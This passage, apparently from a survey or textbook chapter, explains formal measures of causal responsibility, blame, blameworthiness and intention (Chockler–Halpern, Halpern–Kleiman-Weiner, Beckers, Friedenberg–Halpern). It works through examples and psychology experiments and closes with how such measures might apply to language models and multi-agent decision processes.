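Here dr is the degree of responsibility in model M and context u, and Pr is the probability the agent gives to that pair. Each marksman considers ten contexts possible, one for each rifle that could hold the live bullet. If he considers them equally likely, his degree of blame is 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

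| Marksman | Responsibility | Blame before shooting | Blame after learning who had the bullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one with the live bullet | 1 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Each of the other nine | 0 | 1/10 | 0 |

Responsibility and blame can differ because responsibility depends on who actually had the live bullet, while a marksman's blame depends on who he thought might have it. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has the live bullet has blame 1 and responsibility 0, and the values are reversed if he has it but is certain that he doesn't.

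The definition does not specify whose beliefs to use, or from what time. Chockler and Halpern mention what the agent believed before acting, what the agent should have believed, and what the agent believes afterwards. According to the legal scholars Hart and Honoré, different legal theories have used each.

The degree of blame can change a lot depending on whether it is assessed before or after the outcome is known. Suppose Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbor Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs Glenn $300. In Chockler and Halpern's model, 20% of people in Glenn's position would catch a cold anyway, 10% would catch one only if Joe sprays, and 70% would not catch one at all. Before Joe sprays, his degree of blame for a cold is 0.1, which corresponds to an expected cost of $30. Then Glenn catches a cold, which rules out the 70%.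 Of the remaining 30%, a third caught a cold only because Joe sprayed, so his degree of blame rises to 1/3 and the corresponding damages to $100.

Averaging also hides some differences. Suppose instead that all ten rifles hold live bullets, any one bullet would kill, and everyone knows that. A marksman's shot decides the outcome only if the other nine don't fire, so each marksman has responsibility 1/10 and blame 1/10. A man who knows he is firing a fatal bullet then gets the same blame as a man who has a 90% chance of firing a blank. This seems wrong as an account of moral blame. A later measure, the degree of blameworthiness, takes into account how bad refusing would have been for him.

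### Dividing the bill

The degrees of responsibility for one outcome need not add up to 1. The table below compares them with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. In the calculation here, only the winning voters take part, and they arrive in random order. In each order, the voter who secures the majority gets all the credit, and each voter's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders.

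| Result | Responsibility of each winning voter | Sum | Shapley value of each winning voter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 7-4 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 1/7 | 1 |
| 9-2 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 11-0 | 1/6 | 1.83 | 1/11 | 1 |

Degrees of responsibility need not sum to 1, and whether this is a problem depends on what they are used for. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that break Ned's $100 bottle. If both rocks were needed, each child has responsibility 1, so charging them in proportion to responsibility would bring Ned $200. If the rocks hit together and either was enough, each child has responsibility 1/2 and owes $50. Chockler and Halpern point out that American tort law often departs from this seemingly fair split. Under a standard principle, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury, and Ned could recover the whole $100 from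 Suzy if Billy were broke.

It may well be correct for degrees of moral responsibility to add up to more than 1. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that several people can each be fully, though not solely, responsible for the result of a group action.

The Shapley value distinguishes some cases that degree of responsibility treats alike. Chockler and Halpern note that the only voter in a 1-0 election and each winning voter in a 100-99 election have degree 1, although a winning voter in the larger election can fairly say that 99 others voted the same way. The Shapley value is 1 for the only voter and 1/100 for each winning voter in the larger election. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the Shapley value to games in which chance affects the result. In one example, an agent with a 0.8 chance of being able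 to stop an outcome gets a larger share than one with a 0.4 chance.

Shapley shares are better for splitting a bill but worse for identifying who could have prevented an outcome. Any one of the 100 winning voters could have reversed the 100-99 result, which a share of 1/100 doesn't show.

### The smallest change

The degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest change that would make an event decisive. Halpern calls this "admittedly a naive definition" and gives an example. Voter 1 controls 1,000 votes and may split them between the candidates, while voter 2 controls one vote. All 1,001 votes go to Mr. B. Voter 2 would have been decisive if voter 1 had split his votes 500-500. That changes only one variable, so voter 2's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

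As an alternative, Halpern suggests counting how many of the possible changes would make voter 2 decisive. Voter 1 could have divided his votes in 1,000 other ways, and only the even split makes voter 2 decisive, so voter 2's responsibility falls to 1/1000. Halpern also mentions letting responsibility fall exponentially, as 1/2ᵏ, which would give Anna 1/32.

Chockler and Halpern consider giving variables weights. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch collapses. If either load would have been enough, the unweighted measure gives each person responsibility 1/2, while weighting by pounds gives 0.9 and 0.1. But in the example Chockler and Halpern use to motivate weights, the porch can bear 999 pounds, so it takes both loads to collapse it. Each load is then a but-for cause, and each person has responsibility 1. (Their paper gives 1/2,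 which appears to be a slip.) Weights don't change this result, because nothing else has to change for either load to be decisive.

The smallest change is often what matters to an engineer. Chockler and Halpern use the measure to check whether a system can survive failures. If a system needs a condition to hold in at least one state, and it holds in three, each of those states has responsibility 1/3 and the system can lose any two of them. If each of a thousand training examples was enough to teach a model a fact, each has responsibility 1/1000. This low value correctly indicates that deleting one example will have no effect, but someone who ignored examples with tiny shares would ignore all thousand.

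Finding the smallest change can be hard, though. Alechina and colleagues prove that computing the degree of responsibility is NP-complete even for models whose equations contain no negation, so no known method stays fast on every such model as the models grow. The computation is easy for plans where each step has only one set of earlier steps that can make it possible.

The measure also ignores how many causes an event belongs to. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) used a team of four players that wins only if C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does too. If all four fail, the loss has two causes under the 2015 definition: the failures of A, C and D, and the failures of B, C and D. Every player therefore has responsibility 1/3, although C and D belong to both causes and A and B to only one each. This doesn't matter to someone asking how few players would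 have had to do better, but it does to a coach deciding whom to train, because the team can win if only one of A and B fails but never if C or D fails.

### What people say about teams and committees

Chockler and Halpern wanted their definition to capture people's intuitions, and psychologists have tested whether it does. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) asked 40 people recruited online to judge contestants in an invented game show. Each contestant had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times within a time limit. Some teams won if any player succeeded, some needed every player to succeed, and others had mixed rules. Participants first rated how critical player A was to various teams. They then saw nine sets of four results and rated how responsible A was for each result, using sliders from "not at all" to "very much".

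When the team's rule stayed the same, the ratings rose as A came closer to being decisive:

| Other players who must change before A is decisive | 1/(k + 1) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 48 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | 82 |
| 0 | 1 | 90 |

The but-for test alone would give A no responsibility in the first two rows, but people seem to give partial responsibility to players who were not decisive. However, when Lagnado and colleagues kept k at 1 and changed the team's rule, the mean rating rose from 25 to 66, even though the formula gives 1/2 in both cases.

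In one comparison, participants even ranked two cases in the opposite order from the formula. In both cases, all four players on a team failed. If one success was enough to win the game, the formula gives player A responsibility 1, because A's success alone would have changed the result. If all four had to succeed, it gives A 1/4, because the three other players would have to change first. Participants held A more responsible when all four had to succeed.

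Lagnado and colleagues explain this with criticality, their term for how important a player seems to the team before anyone plays. In their simplest version, a player whose success the team needs has criticality 1, and players who can replace one another share it equally. Criticality also fits the finding that people feel less responsible for helping a victim when other bystanders are present. The formula, by contrast, gives every bystander responsibility 1 if one helper would have been enough and nobody helped, however many bystanders there were.

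The formula's predictions correlated at 0.77 with the responsibility ratings, and criticality alone correlated at 0.67. A weighted combination of the two reached 0.90. Replacing the formula with the plain but-for test in that combination lowered the correlation only to 0.89, because the formula and the test made very similar predictions for most of the situations in the study. The experiment is therefore good evidence that criticality matters, but much weaker evidence for the formula's exact fractions (1/2, 1/3 and so on).

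Criticality also helps explain how people judged the team of A, B, C and D. When all four failed, people blamed C and D more than A and B, even though the formula gives all four 1/3. Zultan and colleagues, who found this, had explained it by counting the different ways each player could have become decisive.

Some results fit neither explanation. In the 2013 experiment, A was decisive and fully critical in two winning cases, but received more credit in the one where three changes would have been needed to stop A being decisive (84) than in the one where a single change would have been enough (72). In an earlier game by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, players estimated the number of triangles in a figure, and larger errors drew more blame even when a smaller error would also have failed the threshold. This raises a problem for the formula, because the modeler must decide whether correcting an error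 of five counts as one change or several.

Later studies used committees instead of games. Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, created 170 situations by varying the committee's size, its members' parties, the number of votes required and how people voted. Participants assigned more responsibility to voters who were closer to being decisive, as the formula predicts. They also assigned more to voters who went against their own party or the committee's majority, which k does not measure.

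One explanation is that people learn something about a person from a surprising action. *Lucky or clever?* (Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, 2018) combined how close an action came to being decisive with expectations about the person, and the resulting model closely matched people's judgments in three experiments. A surprising success earned more credit when it suggested good performance in the future and less when it suggested bad performance. Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) applied the same approach to political committees, combining what a vote reveals about the voter's character with the vote's causal role. In both models, causal role is only one part of responsibility, which is more realistic than measuring it by 1/(k + 1) alone.

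*Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) compares five models of criticality. It reanalyzes the 2013 ratings and reports two new experiments that varied the teams' rules and the players' chances of success. The best model based a player's criticality only on the player's chances of being decisive for a win, not for a loss.

Expected responsibility does not always predict how important people will think someone is. Suppose A has one teammate, who succeeds half the time. If the team needs both players to succeed, A is decisive when the teammate succeeds. If it needs only one, A is decisive when the teammate fails. A's probability of being decisive is 1/2 either way, but people judged A more critical when the team needed both.

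## A planted bomb and a hundred fishermen: what agents believed and intended

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame ignores what the agent would have had to give up to act differently. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) consider both that sacrifice and the agent's aims. On their account, judgments of moral responsibility for an outcome depend on whether the agent's action caused it, how blameworthy the agent was for it, and whether the agent intended it. They use the 2015 HP definition of causation and give their own definitions of blameworthiness and intention. They leave open how to combine the three into one verdict.

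### The cost of pulling a lever

The degree of blameworthiness compares the action someone took, a, with an alternative, a′. It starts from how much more likely a made the outcome φ:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

The probabilities come from the agent's epistemic state before acting, so they cover every causal model and context the agent considered possible. The formula then reduces δ if the alternative was more costly:

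degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c(a) is the expected cost of action a, which may include effort, time, danger or distress, and N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. If the agent had several alternatives, the degree is the highest value calculated for any of them.

In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it cannot save five of them, but it cuts the sixth person's chance of death from 1 to 0.2. An agent who leaves the lever alone has blameworthiness 0 for the five deaths, because 1 − 1 = 0. For the sixth death, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is also the degree of blameworthiness if cost is ignored. If the cost to the agent of pulling the lever is 4 units higher than that of leaving it alone, and N is 10, the degree falls to 0.8 × (10 − 4)/10 = 0.48.

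The result depends heavily on N. If standing still has a cost of zero, N could be as low as 5, which gives 0.16, while an N of 100 gives 0.77. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the right reduction is somewhat subjective and expect N to vary with the situation. Comparing two agents under the same N is probably safer than relying heavily on either number alone.

The formula doesn't depend on what happened afterwards, so two equally drunk drivers on the same road are equally blameworthy for a pedestrian's death, even if only one of them causes it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which people made a similar distinction. Their judgments of how wrong an act was depended largely on the agent's state of mind, while their judgments of how much punishment it deserved also depended on the result.

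### Whose probabilities count

Few people would excuse the drunk driver even if he sincerely thought an accident unlikely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also describe a doctor who honestly believes that a drug has no harmful side effects. He is too lazy to read the literature sent to him, which warns of dire effects in patients with a certain heart condition, and a patient with that condition takes the drug and dies. Suppose the literature puts the risk of death at 30%, and the patient would have been safe without the drug. If we ignore costs, the doctor's blameworthiness is 0 by his own probabilities and 0.3 by the ones he would have had after reading. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second number, but their definition, like Chockler and Halpern's definition of degree of blame, allows either.

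Better information can also lower the score. In a story adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, who dies. Jones does not know that another man, Black, was watching and would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith if Jones had not poisoned him. By Jones's own probabilities, Smith would die only if poisoned. But if the score is calculated with the probabilities of someone certain that Black would have succeeded, Smith would have died either way, so Jones has blameworthiness 0 for a death that he intended and caused.

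Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, partly because nobody could be certain of a backup like Black. Even so, "use the beliefs of a well-informed person" seems to be the wrong rule, because it would excuse Jones. The doctor could easily have found the warnings, whereas Jones had no sign of Black. Judging agents by what they could reasonably have found out fits both cases. This standard may still be hard to apply because, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede, people do not have complete probability distributions in mind and would disagree about what a reasonable person's should be.

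### What Louis intended

Louis's cousin Rufus stands between him and an inheritance, so Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. The bomb kills them both. Louis caused and foresaw both deaths, but he seems to have intended only Rufus's.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test whether Louis intended an outcome by asking if he would still have had a reason to act had that outcome been going to happen anyway. In their example, Rufus's death is worth 100 units to Louis, Sibella's is worth nothing, and jail is worth −200. If planting the bomb carries a 10% chance of jail, the expected loss is 20, so planting it is worth 80. The table shows what not planting it would be worth if one or both deaths were going to happen regardless. In the last column, Louis instead wants both people dead and values each death at 50, so planting the bomb is still worth 80.

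| Deaths that would happen anyway | Not planting, if he wants only Rufus dead | Not planting, if he wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

In the original story, Louis would give up the plan if Rufus were going to die anyway, since 100 is more than 80. He would go ahead if only Sibella were going to die anyway. He therefore intended to affect whether Rufus died, and Sibella's death was a side effect. In the changed story, he would give up the plan only if both were going to die anyway. Under the definition, an agent intends to affect the outcomes in a smallest set that would remove the reason to act if they were going to happen anyway. Here that set contains both deaths, so he intended both.

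An agent can intend to affect an outcome without intending the result that occurs. Suppose a surgeon removes part of a cancer patient's lung, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add the condition that an agent intends a particular result only if it is the best of those the agent thought possible.

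This condition causes a problem in an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). An algorithm recommends videos and earns a reward when the user watches. The user watches anything addictive, but sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which earns the highest reward. The algorithm cannot influence whether the user falls asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep and does not intend the ordinary watching that explains its choice of video. Ward and colleagues instead define intention separately for each context, and prove that an agent then intends only outcomes that its decision actually causes, according to its own model of the world.

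Intention also depends on which variables the modeler includes. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can divert it to a side track where it will kill one man. The agent would divert the trolley even if the man were going to survive, so the agent does not intend his death. In the loop version, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley will stop only if it hits the man. The agent intends the hit but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, but intends the death if one variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using one variable if the agent cannot imagine the man surviving the hit.

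The intentions attributed to an agent also depend on which alternatives the modeler compares with the agent's action. Suppose an agent can save George, save Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of new shoes, or do nothing. The agent saves George. Comparing this only with doing nothing shows an intention to save George. The intention to spare the shoes appears only when the modeler includes saving Tom and Jim in the comparison.

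### A bomb with three detonators

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gives a strange result for the firing squad in which all ten rifles hold live bullets. A marksman who is sure that the others will fire believes that the prisoner will die whatever he does, so his δ is 0 and he has no blameworthiness. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame for him was 1/10. If all ten marksmen think alike, none of them is blameworthy. Beckers, who discusses a similar squad, calls it unacceptable that nobody would be responsible.

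In 2012, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed testing instead whether the agent minimized the chance of *causing* the outcome. The marksman rightly fails this test, because he could have held his fire and been sure of not causing the death. Beckers constructs a case in which their test gives the wrong result.

A bomb has three detonators and two switches. Detonator 1 works if only switch 1 is on, detonator 2 works if only switch 2 is on, and detonator 3 works whenever switch 1 is on. Two assassins each control one switch. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, the first assassin leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes.

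| Switch 2 | Switch 1 (chance) | Working detonators | Explosion | Does the setting of switch 2 cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on (0.6) | 3 | yes | no |
| on | off (0.4) | 2 | yes | yes |
| off | on (0.6) | 1 and 3 | yes | yes |
| off | off (0.4) | none | no | no |

Turning on switch 2 raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, but it lowers the chance that the second assassin's choice causes the explosion from 0.6 to 0.4. The surprising entry is the third row, where leaving switch 2 off lets detonator 1 work alongside detonator 3 and so counts as one of two overlapping causes of an explosion that would have happened anyway. Beckers gets the same numbers from the HP definition and from his own counterfactual NESS. Braham and van Hees's test therefore implies that an assassin who wants to avoid responsibility for the explosion should turn on switch 2, even though doing so makes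 the explosion certain.

Beckers concludes that the chance of the outcome comes first and the chance of causing it comes second. On his definition, an agent who does a is responsible for an outcome if a caused it, in the counterfactual NESS sense, and the agent believed that some alternative a′ met one of these conditions:

- The outcome was less likely under a′ than under a.
- The outcome was equally likely under both, but a′ was less likely to cause it.

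The second assassin is responsible because leaving the switch off would have made an explosion less likely. The marksman could not have changed the chance of death by holding his fire, but he is responsible because doing so would have removed any chance that he caused it.

To get a degree of responsibility, Beckers takes the actions that make the outcome least likely and, among those, picks the one least likely to cause it. Call that action a″. If the agent is responsible at all, the degree is

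[Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a″)] + α × max(0, Pr(a causes φ) − Pr(a″ causes φ))

where α is a weight for how much causing the outcome matters. The second assassin gets (1 − 0.6) + α × 0 = 0.4. The marksman gets 0 + α × 1 = α. Beckers does not fix α, and any value above 0.4 makes the marksman more responsible than the man who guaranteed the explosion.

Beckers relates his measure to experiments by the psychologists Kirfel and Lagnado, in which participants judged agents whose actions were typical or atypical for them. Participants held the typical agent more responsible when either of two actions was enough for the outcome, and the atypical agent more responsible when the outcome needed both. Beckers says the psychologists' own account explains the second result well but has trouble with the first.

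Suppose a reliable assassin shoots 90% of the time and a hesitant one 10% of the time, each knows the other's habits, and today both shoot. If one bullet is enough to kill, the reliable assassin's shot raises the chance of death from 0.1 to 1, while the hesitant one's raises it only from 0.9 to 1. If it takes two bullets, the reliable assassin's shot raises the chance from 0 to 0.1, and the hesitant one's raises it from 0 to 0.9. In both cases, ranking the assassins by these increases matches the participants' judgments. The increases use only the first half of Beckers's formula, though, and that half is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's δ. The experiments therefore support the idea that beliefs about the other agent matter, but they give no reason to prefer Beckers's measure to the older one.

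His choice of causal condition makes more of a difference. In an example he takes from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders his gang to join him in shooting someone. They all fire at once, and any one bullet would have killed the victim. If the leader had not acted, the obedient gang would not have either, so his action is a but-for cause of the death. AC3 then excludes the gang members, so the leader is the only cause under the HP definition. Under counterfactual NESS, every shooter is a cause, which is a much better basis for holding them responsible.

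### A hundred fishermen and a dead lake

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) addresses a problem that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed but not solved. A hundred fishermen live by a lake. If ten or more of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, so each overfishes, and the fish die.

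A fisherman's choice affects the outcome only if exactly nine others overfish. Even a fisherman who thinks each of the other 99 is as likely as not to overfish should put the chance of that at about 3 in a billion billion, so each fisherman's blameworthiness is almost 0. Judging them by what they ought to have believed doesn't raise it, because their beliefs were true. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is higher, at 1/91, because 90 others would have to stop overfishing before one fisherman's choice became decisive.

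Friedenberg and Halpern respond by considering what the fishermen could have done together, such as lobbying for a legal limit on catches or installing sensors to monitor them. A model of all the ways people might organize would be enormous, so they just list the epistemic states that a group could have brought about and give each one a cost, including the cost of coordinating. The group's blameworthiness then follows the same formula as an individual's, with epistemic states in place of actions. It is close to 0 if no two fishermen speak the same language, because the cost of coordinating is so high, and close to 1 if a system of fines would have been effective at low cost.

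To divide the group's blameworthiness among its members, Friedenberg and Halpern set three requirements. The shares must add up to the whole group's blameworthiness, renaming people must not change their shares, and someone who adds at least as much to every group's blameworthiness in one situation as in another must get at least as large a share there. The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets requirements of this kind. For agent j in a group of n people,

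share of j = Σ [(|G| − 1)! (n − |G|)! / n!] × [gb(G) − gb(G without j)]

where the sum covers every group G that includes j, |G| is its size and gb is its blameworthiness.

Take three fishermen, A, B and C, who all overfish, and suppose that two of them must stop to save the lake. Coordination is free, and each is certain that the others will overfish unless they agree to stop. One fisherman alone can change nothing, so his blameworthiness is 0, while any two could have saved the lake, so theirs is 1. A's share is:

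| Group including A | Weight | gb with A | gb without A | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| A, C | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| A, B, C | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A's contributions add up to 1/3, and B and C get the same share. If an agreement costs 4 units and N is 10, the blameworthiness of each group of two or three falls to 0.6 and each share falls to 0.2. If instead only A and B share a language, C can't coordinate with anyone, so A and B get 1/2 each and C gets 0, although C overfished just as much. The division depends on who could have helped to organize a rescue, which is only part of what people usually mean by blame.

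The calculation is hard for large groups. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026), which studies how moving agents such as vehicles restrict one another's options, notes that Shapley values for k agents require 2ᵏ counterfactual scenarios. A hundred fishermen would require more than 10³⁰. If the fishermen are interchangeable and the group's blameworthiness is 1, the renaming rule immediately gives each of them 1/100, but real contributors are rarely interchangeable.

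Other ways of valuing a group need no coordination costs. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example in which two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. To value a group of cars, the method keeps that group's actions as they were and assumes every other car does its best to prevent the crash. The Shapley shares are 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second. They add up to 0.88 because there was a 0.12 chance that neither car would have stopped even if both had braked.

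### The beliefs of a committee

Deciding whose beliefs count is harder for a group than for one person. Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate this with a committee of seven that needs four yes votes to pass a bill. Everyone agrees that the bill should pass, but members 1 to 5 vote no, and it fails. Member 1 believes that each of the other six has a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believes that n members applying social pressure could raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points, at a cost of 100n, and that changing her own vote would cost another 2,000. The table compares her with other members, using each member's own beliefs and costs.

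| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's blameworthiness | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | changing her vote would cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 5 | others had a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | she voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Member 3's pessimism about social pressure lowers the group's blameworthiness but slightly raises her own share, because her vote matters more if pressure is less effective. Member 6 voted the right way but still gets a small share of the blame because she could have pressured the others.

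The group's number ranges from 0.157 to 0.560 for the same lost vote. Friedenberg and Halpern say it is unclear what a group's epistemic state should be, and they let the modeler use either one member's epistemic state or society's. The members' shares are guaranteed to add up to the group's number only if the same epistemic state applies to everyone. A court that assessed each member by her own beliefs could end up with shares that don't add up to any of the group's possible numbers.

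A group might have beliefs and goals of its own. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a set of agents as one collective agent if treating their joint behavior as rational and goal-directed predicts it well. One of their examples is a learning system made up of an actor, which chooses actions that a critic will rate highly, and the critic, which predicts rewards. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but together they behave like one agent that does. The fishermen fit this definition badly because they destroy a lake they all want to keep. They can still be blameworthy as a group in Friedenberg and Halpern's sense without being a collective agent.

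The philosopher David Cooper would reject dividing a group's blame among its members. He compared a group's wrongdoing to a stew, whose flavor comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a fixed amount that each one adds. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that he would probably deny that the members' shares must add up to the group's total. This objection would not affect their definition of group blameworthiness, which does not depend on how anyone divides the total.

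### Belief and control in an AI system

Philosophers usually add that a responsible agent must have had control over the action, which leads to long debates about free will. For AI systems, Beckers adopts a much simpler standard: a system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program. A thermostat meets that standard, so whether a system is responsible depends almost entirely on his other conditions.

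*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) sets a much stricter condition. It argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can bind itself to commitments, and that language models cannot do this because they generate text by sampling one likely word (or piece of a word) after another. Beckers could accept much of this, since he defines responsibility for consequences, which he regards as weaker than blame, and says that he is not offering a complete theory.

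His definition does need the system to have probabilities. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether language models behave as if they have them. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions, such as whether to test the patient. They then inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

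Other tests suggest that models' beliefs are only partly coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models come closer to revising their probabilities as probability theory requires. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence and recommends measuring coherence on a graded scale.

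This is fairly good evidence that a capable model can have a simple epistemic state, but blameworthiness requires more. Smolin and Wilder measured beliefs about one yes-or-no fact at a time, whereas δ needs the probability of an outcome under each action the agent could take. They also found that a model's beliefs change meaningfully as it reasons, so it may form a belief in one conversation that the underlying model does not otherwise show. Anyone assessing a harmful answer would have to decide whether to use the model's belief at the start of the conversation or its belief when it acted.

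Asking a model for its reasons is not a reliable way to learn what it intended. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four fairly small language models choose between options that differed in four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones. The attribute that a language model named as most important matched the one inferred from its choices only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the statistical model, since it too is only a reconstruction.

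Ward and colleagues instead test intention through behavior, by making an outcome certain and checking whether the agent then acts differently. In the video game CoinRun, researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin in front of the agent, it still headed for the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. In another test, someone who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the person to call for emergency help. When the question added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests it had intended to get the person help.

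The same test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. If so, it changed more than the one outcome the test was meant to hold fixed.

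### Learning the model from data

So far, the modeler has supplied every probability and cost by hand. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, tried to learn them from records of decisions and then compute Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness. They used a compact probability model that can rule out impossible combinations of events. They also assumed that people more often choose what they value more, which let them estimate an outcome's value from how often people act to bring it about.

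They tried the method on 100,000 simulated lung cancer cases, 7,446 records from a game about managing a team, and 360 answers to trolley problems. In one trolley problem, the agent can divert a trolley from a hundred people toward a side track where the agent's family may be standing. When the chance that the family is there rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the agent's blameworthiness for the family's deaths after diverting the trolley rises from 0.264 to 0.554. If the agent does nothing, blameworthiness for the hundred deaths falls from 0.153 to 0.110, because diverting the trolley would have been more likely to kill the family.

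These changes go in the right direction, but that is a weak test because Hammond and Belle had no independent measure of the correct scores. They checked only that scores were zero where expected and that comparisons between scores came out as expected. In the management game, players did not clearly favor the strategies that made them happier. This casts doubt on the assumption about values, although the players may have misreported their strategies.

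The method also needs a fixed list of variables, and the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no variable added. In the trolley model, which has 23 variables, logical constraints rule out all but 180 of the more than 8 million combinations. Hammond and Belle could write those constraints because they had designed the trolley problems themselves.

A further assumption is that the recorded context includes everything that directly influenced the decision. Otherwise the data would show only what tends to accompany an action, but blameworthiness depends on what the action would cause. Smolin and Wilder's approach could supply some of the missing probabilities when the agent is a language model, but not the causal equations or the costs.

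## Agents play a card game: responsibility when later actions answer earlier ones

Some actions respond to earlier ones, unlike those of a voter or a fisherman who acts once without seeing what the others do. A doctor treating a patient over several days adjusts the treatment as the patient improves or declines, and one software agent may correct another's mistake. In such cases, changing an early action also changes the later actions that respond to it. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that the but-for test and the HP definition can then both pick out the wrong actions.

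### A decision process as equations

The process named in that title is a standard model of several agents acting over a series of time steps. At each step the world is in some state, and each agent observes part of it. An agent's information state is the information it uses to choose an action, such as its hand of cards and the score. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each information state. The current state and everyone's actions determine the probability of each possible next state.

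To get a causal model, Triantafyllou and colleagues write an equation for each of these, with a separate noise variable U in each one:

- State: Sₜ = f(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, U)
- Observation: Oₜ = f(Sₜ, U)
- Information state: Iₜ = f(Iₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ, U)
- Action: Aₜ = f(Iₜ, U)

The noise variables are exogenous and stand for chance, so a context fixes one whole run of the process. An intervention on an agent's action at step 3 leaves all the noise unchanged. The agents still follow their policies after step 3, so their later actions may change in response.

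### What the probabilities leave open

A decision process comes with probabilities, not with noise variables, and even complete knowledge of the probabilities does not settle what would have happened. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show this with an example that has four possible outcomes. Suppose they are conditions a patient could end up in after one of two treatments:

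| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under treatment a | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under treatment b | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

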